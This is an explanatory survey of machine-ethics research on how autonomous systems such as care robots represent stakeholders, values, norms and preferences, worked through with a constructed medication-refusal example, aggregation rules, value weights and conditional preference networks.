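# How autonomous systems represent stakeholders' preferences and social context when they make ethical decisions

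## The decision problem and its parts

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave towards people in ethically acceptable ways. One of its problems is how a machine should choose between actions when each is good for some people and bad for others, and no person is there to decide. Researchers have proposed various systems that make this choice using an explicit model of the people involved, their needs and preferences, and the social situation.

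Suppose a care robot brings evening medicine to an elderly man who lives alone, and he refuses it. The robot can wait, remind him again, tell his daughter, or call the nurse who works for his care provider. Waiting respects his decision but may harm his health, which the robot could protect by calling the nurse without his agreement.

Similar products are already on the market. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. ElliQ keeps track of its user's medicines and can notify a caregiver when the user feels unwell. (Two of the paper's seven authors work for the manufacturer.) It runs on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This lets them answer questions and hold a conversation. An agent built on a language model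 is software that turns the model's output into actions, such as a phone call or a database search, and feeds the results back so that the model can continue a task over many steps.

Asking a human is not always a good remedy. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) gives the example of a large accident, after which software may have to pick a hospital and a route for each ambulance. Requiring a human to approve every choice could slow the rescue. The care robot has time to ask someone, but that would mean telling the daughter or calling the nurse, and the patient may object to both.

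### The terms

A *stakeholder* is a person or institution that the system's actions affect, whether or not they use it. Here the stakeholders are the patient, the daughter and the care provider. The patient is also the *primary user*, the stakeholder on whose behalf the robot acts. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a phone that decides how to ring. Its stakeholders include the caller, the person called, the people nearby and a library that wants silence. The paper also distinguishes stakeholders who can act within a system from those who merely have an interest in it. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician make decisions and the patient generally does not, so a system that modelled only the decision-makers would leave out the person with the most at stake.

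A *need* is something a person must have to avoid harm, whether they want it or not. A *preference* is a person's ranking or scoring of options or outcomes, and an *outcome* is the state of affairs an action leads to. The patient needs his medicine but prefers not to take it. He may also dislike being reminded but be glad an hour later that the reminder worked, so his preferences over actions can conflict with his preferences over outcomes.

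A *value* is a broad aim, such as privacy or safety, that an action can promote or demote. People who share the same values often rank them differently, and one person's ranking can change with circumstances. Murukannaiah and colleagues imagine Charlie, who is visually impaired and puts safety above privacy when he travels. His software therefore photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. When he travels with Dave, a friend he trusts, he has no reason to give up that privacy. A person's *value system* is their ordering of values, together with what each value means in the given domain.

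In a small test of such an ordering, described in *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving*, Poulsen and Burmeister showed four experts the same care robot scene several times, changing only how the person receiving care rated values such as autonomy and privacy. The robot behaved differently each time, and three of the four experts judged its care sensitive to the person's values. The evidence is thin because only four experts took part and the scenes were prepared. The test also addressed only whether the robot's behaviour followed the ratings, which is much easier to establish than whether the ratings were right.

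A *norm* is a rule saying what someone must, may or must not do under given conditions. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) notes that the word covers both ordinary manners and law. Norms and values can conflict, and they also work differently inside a machine. According to Sileno and Zurek's *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026), conduct either meets or breaks a norm, but it promotes or demotes a value by degrees. They warn against equating this with the difference between procedure and result, since a norm can demand a result and a value can attach to a procedure.

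Their formal sketch expresses the difference as a two-step choice. For each situation *s*, the norms define a set of acceptable actions. A value function *v(s, a)* then scores each action *a* in that situation, and the machine takes the acceptable action with the highest score. If the set is empty, the norms conflict and the machine needs another way to resolve the conflict. The size of the set depends on a default that the designer has to pick. Suppose no rule mentions phoning the patient's daughter. The robot may phone her if everything not forbidden is acceptable, but not if only explicitly permitted or obligatory actions are.

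*Social context* means the facts about place, activity, the people present and their relationships that determine which norms and preferences apply. For example, according to Berlinger and colleagues, the robot ElliQ should not bring up medication while its user has a guest.

### Moor's distinction

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by the role ethics plays in them. The weakest kind, an *ethical impact agent*, is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, including a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that checks the available funds before paying out and a cockpit alarm that warns a pilot when the plane is too close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information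 about a variety of situations and works out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. *Full ethical agents*, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents and leave the question of full ones open.

An implicit care robot might follow a fixed script that reminds the patient twice, ten minutes apart, and then calls the nurse. Whoever wrote the script weighed the patient's irritation against his health once, for every patient and every evening. An explicit robot would store those considerations as data and weigh them each time it decides. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A robot that looks up fixed scores in a table and adds them falls somewhere between the two.

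The distinction between implicit and explicit agents matters more when a decision involves several people's views. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, observe that the designers of an implicit agent can combine the stakeholders' concerns by hand, though painstakingly, and build in the result. An explicit agent, which makes its own moral decisions, has to combine them while it runs.

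*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether a machine can have ethics at all. Weak notions of a machine "having an ethics" fall short of what people normally mean by the phrase, and notions strong enough to describe an artificial moral agent may describe nothing that exists. Moor replied to a similar worry by arguing that a chess program plays well without consciousness, because it gets adequate information and processes it well. That reply seems enough for present purposes, since a program can weigh a daughter's wishes against her father's without being a moral agent. The harder question is whether it has the right information about either of them. Moor also suggested that a robot without empathy might instead use a database of human needs and the behavioural signs that go with them, which is an early sketch of a stakeholder model.

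He also distinguished a robot's ability to make a decision well from its permission to make it. A robot might be able to choose someone's next meal, but she might still have good reason to want to choose it herself.

### From one theory to several people

The simplest way to build an ethical machine is to pick a moral theory and program it. Utilitarianism looks the most convenient because it is already a calculation. For each possible action, the machine adds up the pleasure of everyone affected, subtracts their displeasure, and then takes the action with the highest total. This method counts every stakeholder, but it measures what happens to them by pleasure and displeasure rather than by a standard they chose, and it can sacrifice one person to the majority.

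Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson preferred to balance several duties, any of which can override another. Their robot, which Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes, closely resembles the one in the example. It reminds a patient to take a medicine and emails an overseer if the patient keeps refusing. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest good that taking it could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the good to be lost. The robot uses this information to compute how far it is satisfying or violating its duties to benefit the patient, prevent harm and respect the patient's autonomy. A learning algorithm derived the principle for balancing these duties from cases in which humans had decided the right answer. Under this principle, the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever not doing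 so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

In slides from a later talk, hosted by Internet2 (2017), the Andersons extend the scheme to seven duties and score each action against each duty. On respect for autonomy, reminding scores 0, warning −1 and notifying someone −2. The table has a column for each duty, and the patient is the only person those duties concern. A daughter could appear as someone to notify, but the table has no place to record what she wants.

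The Andersons also wrote that such machines should not make autonomous decisions in situations where ethicists disagree. Such disagreement is hard to avoid. Nallur found no consensus on which ethical theory suits any particular domain, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) cites the same lack of consensus as its reason for not simply implementing a settled doctrine. Some researchers respond by using several theories at once, an idea that has gained popularity according to the survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025). This helps with disagreement among philosophers, but not with disagreement among stakeholders, such as a father and daughter who disagree about a phone call.

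Other researchers represented the stakeholders themselves. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 survey by Yu, Shen and colleagues, separates frameworks in which one agent judges actions from frameworks in which several parties reach a decision together, sometimes by voting. Liao and colleagues gave each stakeholder a stand-in component inside the machine, which they call an avatar. Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms. In 2020, Murukannaiah and colleagues complained that most work on AI and ethics still had a "single-party mindset", and asked for agents that model the value preferences of everyone their actions affect.

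More recently, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) adopts the stand-in design because keeping the stakeholders separate makes the system more flexible and modular. In principle, a designer can replace the manufacturer's rules without changing the family's. The approach is still uncommon, though. Sileno and Zurek find that very little of the older research on norms has carried over into current work on AI alignment, which mostly adjusts language models through training data or written principles.

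### The care robot, with numbers

The following example is constructed, and its scores are invented. Each stakeholder rates each option from 0 to 10.

| | Wait | Remind again | Tell the daughter | Call the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Daughter | 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Care provider | 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | 11 | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| **Worst score** | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

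If the robot chooses the option with the highest total, it tells the daughter, which scores 19. If it chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best, a rule known as *maximin*, it reminds the patient again, because nobody rates that below 5. Counting first choices doesn't settle the decision, because each stakeholder has a different one. Any procedure that turns several people's preferences into one choice is an *aggregation rule*. Even adding up the ratings assumes that a 10 from the patient means as much as a 10 from his daughter.

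The result also depends on whom the robot counts. If it counts only the patient, it waits. If it leaves out only the daughter, waiting ties with reminding at 11. ElliQ's maker has dealt with this partly by giving people different powers instead of different scores. Berlinger and colleagues report that a caregiver may suggest a goal, but the robot promotes it only if the user agrees, and that clinicians whom the user has connected can set medication instructions themselves.

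One possible source for the scores is outsiders' opinions, which Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) collected for almost exactly this case in *Ethics 4.0*. They had 524 people, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, read one of eight versions of a story in which a human or robot carer faces a patient who refuses medication. Participants found it more acceptable for the carer to respect the refusal than to put the patient's health first, yet they rated the carer who respected it as less competent and less trustworthy, though warmer. A designer might therefore fill in the table differently depending on whether they asked the public what is acceptable or whom they trust. The designer would not learn from either question what this patient or this daughter wants.

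Now suppose it is night, and the daughter's score for being told falls from 10 to 4 because she would be asleep. The total for telling her drops to 13, so a robot that adds up scores now chooses the nurse option, which has the highest total at 18. Maximin still favours a reminder. If the robot that adds up scores had stored the daughter's preferences without the time of day, it would have woken her. But storing preferences for every situation is difficult, because ten yes-or-no facts like this one already make 1,024 possible situations.

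Norms can rule out an option before the system adds up any scores. Suppose the daytime scores still apply, but the patient has never agreed to let the robot discuss his health with his family, so a privacy norm forbids telling his daughter. Calling the nurse then has the highest remaining total, but the patient rates it at 0, below the 2 he gave to telling his daughter. By his own scores, a rule meant to protect him has left him worse off. Sileno and Zurek acknowledge that hard constraints can exclude conduct that scores well, that norms may fail to promote the values they are meant to serve, and that someone therefore has to keep reviewing them.

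After choosing an option, the robot still has to carry it out. The option "tell the daughter" doesn't specify how much to tell her or what to do if she doesn't answer. If the patient swallows the pill while the phone is ringing, the scores that justified the call no longer apply, so the robot needs a way to notice the change and hang up.

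## Who is represented, and who speaks for them

The care robot's table has a row each for the patient, his daughter and the care provider, but none for the nurse who would have to come out in the evening or the patients she would reach late as a result. Adding a row for either could change what the robot does. An aggregation rule can't determine whether to add them, because it only combines the rows already in the table.

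### Baum's three questions

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020) divides the designer's job into three decisions: whose views count (*standing*), how the system finds out what those views are (*measurement*), and how it combines them (*aggregation*). In the care robot's table, standing determines the rows, measurement provides the scores, and aggregation determines which column is chosen.

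Baum argues that designers cannot avoid taking an ethical position by building machines that learn their ethics from society instead of from a programmer, though seeming to avoid one is part of their appeal. A machine could poll people on who should have standing, but somebody must first decide whom to poll. He compares this to women's suffrage in the United States, which depended at first on a vote among men.

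One of his examples is a self-driving car. Driving faster suits the people inside, while driving slower saves energy and suits almost everyone else. According to a study he cites, a car's programming can change its energy efficiency by 13%. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, it gives standing only to them, even if no one at the manufacturer ever discussed it.

The occupant might be an environmentalist who drives fast. The car will speed if it copies her driving, but save energy if it follows her answer about how she ought to drive. Both methods are easy to build, and each arguably captures her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. He attributes much of that spread to the method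 of measurement.

His example of aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Because every exchange changed its behaviour, the most persistent users had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Microsoft had, in effect, unintentionally built a voting system in which people could vote as often as they liked.

Baum thinks all this strengthens the case for programming in a fixed moral theory. The gain looks small, since by his own account the designer of a utilitarian program must also decide who has standing, including whether future people count. In a follow-up paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) adds that people may try to shift society's values in order to bias the machines that learn from them. At the extreme, Baum suggests, they could change who makes up society, through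 fertility policy or even genocide. Giving everyone an equal say does not protect against this, because the manipulation changes who is counted.

### Criteria for standing

Under a widely accepted definition, a stakeholder is anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. The definition comes from value-sensitive design, a method for considering human values early in the design of a technology. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to a program that predicts for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rightly includes the judge, but it also includes the owner of a for-profit prison, who earns more if the program predicts too much crime.

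A legislator who makes policy on such programs may not qualify, since she never uses them and they are unlikely to affect her. One could object that angry voters would affect her, so Ajmani and colleagues imagine a lawfully elected alien who lives light-years away and doesn't care what happens on Earth. The definition excludes the alien, although many people would think an elected policymaker should have a say.

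Their alternative, taken from management research, is *legitimacy*: a person counts if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. This criterion excludes the prison owner and includes the alien, though the case for including the alien is less convincing. An election gives the alien authority over the program, but it isn't obvious that the program therefore owes the alien anything, and the proof gives no argument for that step. The criterion also leaves the designer with the hard part, working out who has a moral claim. For example, the care provider has a contract for the robot's services and the daughter has none, so her row in the table depends entirely on whether the robot has a moral obligation to her.

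Ajmani and colleagues also consider a rule that prioritises systematically marginalised people, so that a previously convicted member of a racial minority would outrank the prison owner. This helps decide how much weight each stakeholder gets, but it doesn't reduce the number of stakeholders, and the number matters when a machine has to model all of them. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing system. Value-sensitive design reduces the number by letting the designer choose "key" stakeholders, but this brings back the discretion that a definition of "stakeholder" was supposed to limit.

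### Three ways to draw up the list

Most proposals for working systems build a decision about who counts as a stakeholder into their architecture. One approach starts from the user. *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, describes a personal agent with one primary stakeholder, its user, and secondary stakeholders who change with the context. In Singh's example, Frank has promised to share his location with his mother, Grace, and is visiting his aunt, Hope. Sharing it with everyone would please Frank, sharing it only with Grace would meet her concern for his safety, and sharing it with nobody would protect Hope's privacy. Hope is a stakeholder because revealing Frank's location during the visit also reveals hers. Elessar, an agent design from the same research group, takes this approach.

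The list stays short and fits the situation, but the agent has to notice that Hope is there and find out what she wants. A fixed council avoids that problem. In the smart home that Liao and colleagues imagined, the family, the manufacturer and the law always supply the norms, so people can check in advance who is on the council. But no one on the council represents a guest, who has to rely on whatever the law says about guests.

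*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intermediate approach for systems that make recommendations, such as travel planners. Language-model agents represent users, providers such as hotels, and third parties such as local communities. The designer can run all the agents for every request, or activate only those that are relevant or whose goals recent recommendations have neglected. The paper reports no tests of the framework.

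A third approach includes every party to a *sociotechnical system*, which is a set of people and organisations together with the software and devices that serve them. Murukannaiah and colleagues based the research programme they set out in 2020 on this approach. They call a stakeholder who can act within the system a *principal*. The nurse in a hospital transfer is a principal, but the patient usually is not. Who counts as a principal depends on the setting, so the care robot's patient is one at home, where he can refuse the pill.

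*ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, similarly distinguishes active stakeholders, who specify, build or influence a system, from passive ones, whom it only affects. But a developer who helped build the system and has since changed jobs is an active stakeholder without being a principal in running it.

Under the 2020 proposal, people can influence the system at two stages. While designers are specifying the system, all its stakeholders state their values and may negotiate over the rules. Each offer is a complete specification, which the others can accept, reject or answer with a counteroffer. The resulting specification reflects a *systemic ethical posture*, such as making outcomes as equal as possible or maximizing total welfare. Once the system is running, each agent has an *individual ethical posture*, which governs how it responds to the preferences of the principals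 its actions affect. For example, an agent might keep a measure of guilt that rises whenever it acts against a principal's preferences, and avoid actions that would increase it.

Read literally, that second definition leaves out the patient on the stretcher, who would depend for protection on rules that others apply. Murukannaiah and colleagues may not have intended this, because elsewhere they ask agents to reason about the preferences of all stakeholders. They also want tools that check a specification for bias, such as making a phone always put safety above privacy, and simulations that show stakeholders the specification's consequences before they agree to it. They present these as open problems in a research agenda.

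### Speaking for people who are absent

When a system cannot ask a person what they value, someone else has to write the agent that represents them. In the framework of Forster and colleagues, the user types a request and can refine it in conversation. Designers collect everyone else's values beforehand from existing research, surveys, interviews, design workshops or *personas* (descriptions of imagined people), and write those values into the instructions for each party's agent. The user can correct her agent if it misunderstands her, but a resident of an overcrowded tourist town can't correct his, because he doesn't know that the conversation is happening.

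Language models can also simulate the stakeholders. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) contains 8,707 household scenes in which a robot must choose between actions that favour different values. Its profiles, which include age, country and occupation, come from real respondents to an international survey. Language models then invented each scene, named the people whom the robot's decision would affect, and wrote each person's reaction to every action in the first person. A model extracted the value behind each action from these reactions.

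An automatic filter checked the results, and its judgments of the value labels matched those of two of the authors almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum). The check covered whether the labels fitted the reactions, and gives little evidence about whether real people in those homes would have reacted that way.

Baum calls all of this measurement by proxy, and it again raises his earlier questions of who serves as the proxy and how the system measures the proxy's opinion. Parents usually speak for children. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, but Baum thinks that excluding children may matter little as long as their parents have standing, since parents invest so heavily in them. This works less well when parent and child want different things. In Liao and colleagues' smart home, the teenager caught smoking has the most to lose, and a stand-in for the family could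 easily speak for his parents rather than for him. Future people don't yet have parents to represent them. Animals can't answer a questionnaire, and Baum notes that a designer who infers their wishes from behaviour or brain scans has to make sweeping assumptions.

Bystanders could speak for themselves, but usually nobody has asked them. Murukannaiah and colleagues count the people near a ringing phone as stakeholders, but the phone may have no profile of a stranger on a train. It could assume that she wants what most passengers want, follow the train's rules on noise, or ignore her. The assumption may be wrong, and the rules protect her only to the extent that whoever wrote them considered people like her. The phone would also have to recognise her as a stranger, and some current agents mistake strangers for their owners. The phone could still learn from her reaction. Murukannaiah and colleagues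 propose that agents learn partly from other people's approval and disapproval, so an angry look might make the phone quieter next time.

### Ethics in the large

Chopra and Singh (2018) argue in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* that research on machine ethics has concentrated too much on the individual agent. Their example is Jean Valjean, who steals a loaf of bread in *Les Misérables* to feed his sister's family. He has no good option, because stealing is wrong and so is letting the family starve. Chopra and Singh fault the society that put him in this position and decline to judge Valjean himself.

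They therefore ask whether a whole sociotechnical system is ethical. They define a system as ethical at a moment *t*, relative to a set of values *V*, if and only if its outcomes at *t* fit *V*. The definition refers to outcomes because people can follow every rule and still produce a bad result. Suppose a lender's algorithm uses no racial criterion but rejects creditworthy black applicants, and a regulator finds that the lender broke no rule and wasn't negligent. The lender is not to blame, but it is still *accountable*, meaning that the regulator can call on it to explain itself. The regulator can then close the loophole and require lenders to report their outcomes every quarter.

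Chopra and Singh use the term *governance* for this process, in which stakeholders agree on norms, watch what happens and revise the norms. For driverless cars, the stakeholders might include owners, passengers, manufacturers, garages, insurers, road authorities, regulators and the public. The agents have a simpler job, which is mostly to follow the norms. Chopra and Singh point out that driving schools teach people to keep their hands on the wheel and don't cover grand ethical dilemmas.

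But Valjean still has to decide what to do tonight, and reforming French society would not feed the children by then. Singh, in later work with Murukannaiah and colleagues, partly accepts this objection. They observe that existing work on consent examines apparent violations after the fact, as a court does, whereas an agent has to make decisions "on the fly". Norms also have gaps, and software has to act before stakeholders have filled them. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a car manufacturer listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. This breaks no norm in their imagined system, but it conflicts with the passengers' privacy.

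Stakeholders could agree on excellent norms and still get a robot that ignores them, because even clear instructions may not determine what an agent does. Han and colleagues tested ten models that process images and text, of a kind that roboticists use for planning. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preferences, the models chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average.

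The definition also depends on *V*, and someone has to choose whose values *V* represents. Chopra and Singh accept that each of two systems can be ethical by its own values and unethical by the other's. They make a persuasive case for where to look for the cause of a bad choice, but the people who govern the system still have to answer Baum's question about standing.

### Whose views get in

The people closest to a system seem to get most of the attention. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers from a search that ended in November 2023, found that researchers focused mainly on developers and users, although some had catalogued other groups. It also warned that combining values could over-represent powerful stakeholders, such as designers and owners, compared with users, but it did not measure how often this happens.

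Developers' instructions to working agents give more direct evidence. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) studied 40,079 files that configure coding agents, AI systems that write software. Ethics-related statements appeared in 39.4% of the files. They mostly concerned developers, maintainers and other members of the project's community, and less often the people who would use the finished software. There were exceptions, such as an instruction for answering product reviews that forbade the agent to ask anyone to change their rating. Accountability, mainly in the form of human approval, appeared in 20.6% of files, and the wellbeing of people, society or the environment in 0.6%. All the files came from open-source projects, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow the instructions.

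Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially. While 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% had involved such people in its development. Similarly, 28% said it affected the general public, but only 4% had involved them. Expecting a system to affect a group made no significant difference to whether developers involved that group. When asked who decides whom to involve, respondents most often named the development team (44%), followed by senior executives and the legal team (35% each). Most respondents came from a paid survey platform, and the questions covered AI products in general. A developer could also model people's preferences without meeting them, but would then be relying on proxies.

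*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) recommends that affected people be involved before designers fix the core choices, and that they help decide whether the system should exist. Kallina and colleagues also interviewed ten of their respondents, and none described setting a system's objectives with its intended users or the other people it would affect. Nearly all said the objective came from their own management or a client's.

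## Ways of writing down what people prefer

The care robot's table recorded each stakeholder's view of an option as a number from 0 to 10. A designer could instead store a ranking, a set of weighted values or a list of conditional statements. These formats differ in how much they require of a person and in what the robot can work out from the answers.

### Scores and rankings

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, so that *u(x)* is greater than *u(y)* exactly when the person prefers *x* to *y*. This condition fixes only the order of the numbers. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. The patient scored waiting at 10, another reminder at 6 and calling the nurse at 0. Under their definition, the 6 means that he is indifferent between a certain reminder and a gamble with a 60% chance of waiting and a 40% chance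 of calling the nurse. They proved that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few consistency rules has such a function.

A ranking keeps only the order of the options: wait, remind, tell the daughter, call the nurse. People may find a ranking easier to give than scores, but it gives the robot less information. With scores, maximin favored the reminder over telling the daughter. With rankings, the lowest place anyone gives either option is third, so the two tie under the same rule.

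Scores can also leave out what happened earlier. Many learning systems add up a separate reward for each step. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that such sums can't easily express a preference for keeping promises. If the robot promised on Monday never to phone the daughter after nine, its description of Tuesday evening has to include that promise for the reward to depend on it.

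Both formats need an entry for every complete outcome, so the list soon gets long. A designer can shorten it by scoring small groups of features and combining the scores. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, compare two ways of combining them. Adding the scores suits utilitarianism, because a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. Taking the lowest score suits the view that one serious violation spoils the whole option. They also note that some ethical theories only rank actions, and a designer who turned those rankings into numbers would have to invent the amounts.

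### Weights on values

A score for a whole option doesn't show why a person likes it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a value system into two parts. The first, the *grounding*, defines what each value means in the domain with a function that measures how far an option promotes it. The second describes how a particular person combines those measurements into an order of preference, for example by weighting them.

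In their example, a driver chooses between two routes. Efficiency means time and sustainability means fuel, and both count as costs, so the numbers are negative. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency matters twice as much to the driver, the totals are:

- City: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- Highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

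The driver takes the highway, although it is slower and efficiency is the more important value. The large saving in fuel makes up for the small loss of time.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. Halving the unit of time, for example, turns 1.8 into 3.6 and 2.1 into 4.2. The totals are then −9.2 and −9.6, and the same weights favour the city. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, recommends measuring every value on one bounded scale, from complete neglect to perfect compliance. This helps, but a designer still has to decide what counts as complete neglect of someone's privacy, which amounts to choosing a unit.

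People can also disagree about the grounding itself. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people roughly share it and differ only in their weights, though they acknowledge that this need not be true. Fairness, for instance, can mean balanced give and take or an equal workload. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* allows each agent its own grounding. In the care example, the father and daughter might both put his dignity first, but he might take it to mean being left alone while she takes it to mean not letting him become helplessly ill. A robot that recorded only their weights would miss this disagreement.

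Weights can also serve as minimum standards. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024), each agent has a required level for every value and accepts a proposition only if the proposition reaches all of them. In the paper's example, the agent requires 1 on value Q and 2 on value P. It rejects a proposition that scores 2 on Q and 1 on P, because the surplus on Q can't make up for the shortfall on P. It accepts three others and has no way to choose between them.

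The format can also mark a weight as indeterminate with a question mark. This is more honest than inventing a number, but a proposition with a question mark for a value always passes the test for that value. For example, if the robot doesn't know how a phone call would affect the patient's privacy, privacy can't count against the call.

### Orderings tied to a context

A person may find it easier to say which of two values comes first than to give either a weight, and the answer may depend on the situation. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* suggests letting the hierarchy of values change with context. A simple way to store this is as pairs of the form (value A over value B, in context *c*). For Charlie, the visually impaired traveller, the software could hold two:

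- (safety over privacy, travelling alone)
- (privacy over safety, travelling with Dave)

With the same two values and no contexts, it could store only one of these.

The pairs don't show how much privacy Charlie would give up for a little safety. Software that always puts the higher value first would send the driver in the earlier example through the city, however much fuel that used. The pairs also need a grounding, since they don't show which actions protect privacy. And they can contradict each other. Charlie might separately put privacy over safety, safety over independence and independence over privacy, which leaves no value on top.

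Contexts can overlap. If Charlie has one ordering for travelling with Dave and a different one for travelling at night, the software needs another rule for travelling with Dave at night. Five values make ten pairs in every context, so a complete record gets long quickly.

### Conditional preference networks

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, describes an outcome by its features and stores preferences about one feature at a time. Each preference may depend on other features, called its *parents*. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei et al., 2018) uses the standard example, "I prefer red wine to white wine if meat is served." The statement applies all else being equal, so it compares two meals that both include meat and differ only in the wine.

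Suppose the patient accepts that the robot has to tell someone about a missed dose. The robot must decide whom to tell, when and how. Each feature has two possible values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. The patient makes five statements:

| Feature | Condition | He prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom | none | his daughter to the nurse |
| When | if his daughter | tomorrow to tonight |
| When | if the nurse | tonight to tomorrow |
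| How | if tonight | a text to a call |
| How | if tomorrow | a call to a text |

The robot finds his favourite outcome by reading down the table. He prefers his daughter. If it is his daughter, he prefers tomorrow, and if it is tomorrow, he prefers a call. This method works in any network whose dependencies don't form a loop.

To compare two other outcomes, the robot looks for a chain of single changes, each of which makes the outcome worse according to one of the statements. Calling the daughter tomorrow is best, followed by texting her tomorrow and then texting her tonight. Calling her tonight and texting the nurse tonight are each one step below texting her tonight. Both are better than calling the nurse tonight, which is better than calling the nurse tomorrow. Texting the nurse tomorrow is worst.

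Eight outcomes make 28 pairs, and the five statements determine his preference in 27 of them. The exception is calling the daughter tonight versus texting the nurse tonight. The first involves the person he prefers and the second the method he prefers, and no chain of statements connects the two outcomes. He may know which he would rather have, but a CP-net can't record that preference because each statement compares outcomes that differ in a single feature.

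A CP-net saves more statements as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 outcomes, but if each feature depends on at most two others, 40 statements are enough. The saving disappears when each feature depends on all the earlier ones, because *n* features then need 2ⁿ − 1 statements, only one fewer than the number of outcomes. A CP-net also doesn't record how strong a preference is, so it can't show whether the patient mildly dislikes a late call or dreads it. Comparing two outcomes in a large network can take a very long time.

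### The distance between wishes and ethics

Loreggia, Rossi, Mattei and Venable proposed using CP-nets for ethical priorities as well as personal preferences. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable had reasoned that ethical principles rank possible decisions, as preferences do. They also drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who saw a moral code as a ranking of preference rankings. A machine could apply this idea by measuring how far someone's CP-net is from a "moral" one.

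In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe a system that stores one network for the person's preferences and another for the ethical priorities, and measures the distance between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the system acts on the preferences. Otherwise it works through the person's ordering until it finds an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold. In *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) add that the networks can come from different parties, such as a patient and his care provider.

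Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues define the distance between two networks as a count of their disagreements over pairs of outcomes. A pair adds 1 if the networks order it in opposite ways, and nothing if they order it the same way or both leave it open. A pair that only one network orders adds a penalty of at least 0.5 but less than 1. They scale the total so that 0 means the same ordering and 1 means the reverse. Because the exact count is slow to compute, they also give two approximations. One turns each network into a complete ranking by taking the features in a fixed order, then counts the pairs that the two rankings order in opposite ways.

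Suppose the ethical network in the care example matches the patient's except on one line: if the robot tells the daughter, it should do so tonight, because a missed dose shouldn't wait. This difference reverses 4 of the 28 pairs, a distance of about 0.14. If the two networks differed only on whom to tell, they would reverse 16 pairs, a distance of about 0.57. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would ignore the disagreement about timing and leave the news until morning, even though the delay might harm him. A disagreement about a feature that others depend on reverses more pairs, but the distance doesn't measure how much harm a reversal would do.

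Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues lacked real data, so they tested the approximations on randomly generated networks, 1,000 for each size from two to nine features. With nine features, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximations took 27 milliseconds. The researchers also checked which of two networks was nearer to a third, and the approximations contradicted the exact distance in about 9% and 13% of cases. *CPMetric* (2018) proposes training a neural network to estimate the distance instead.

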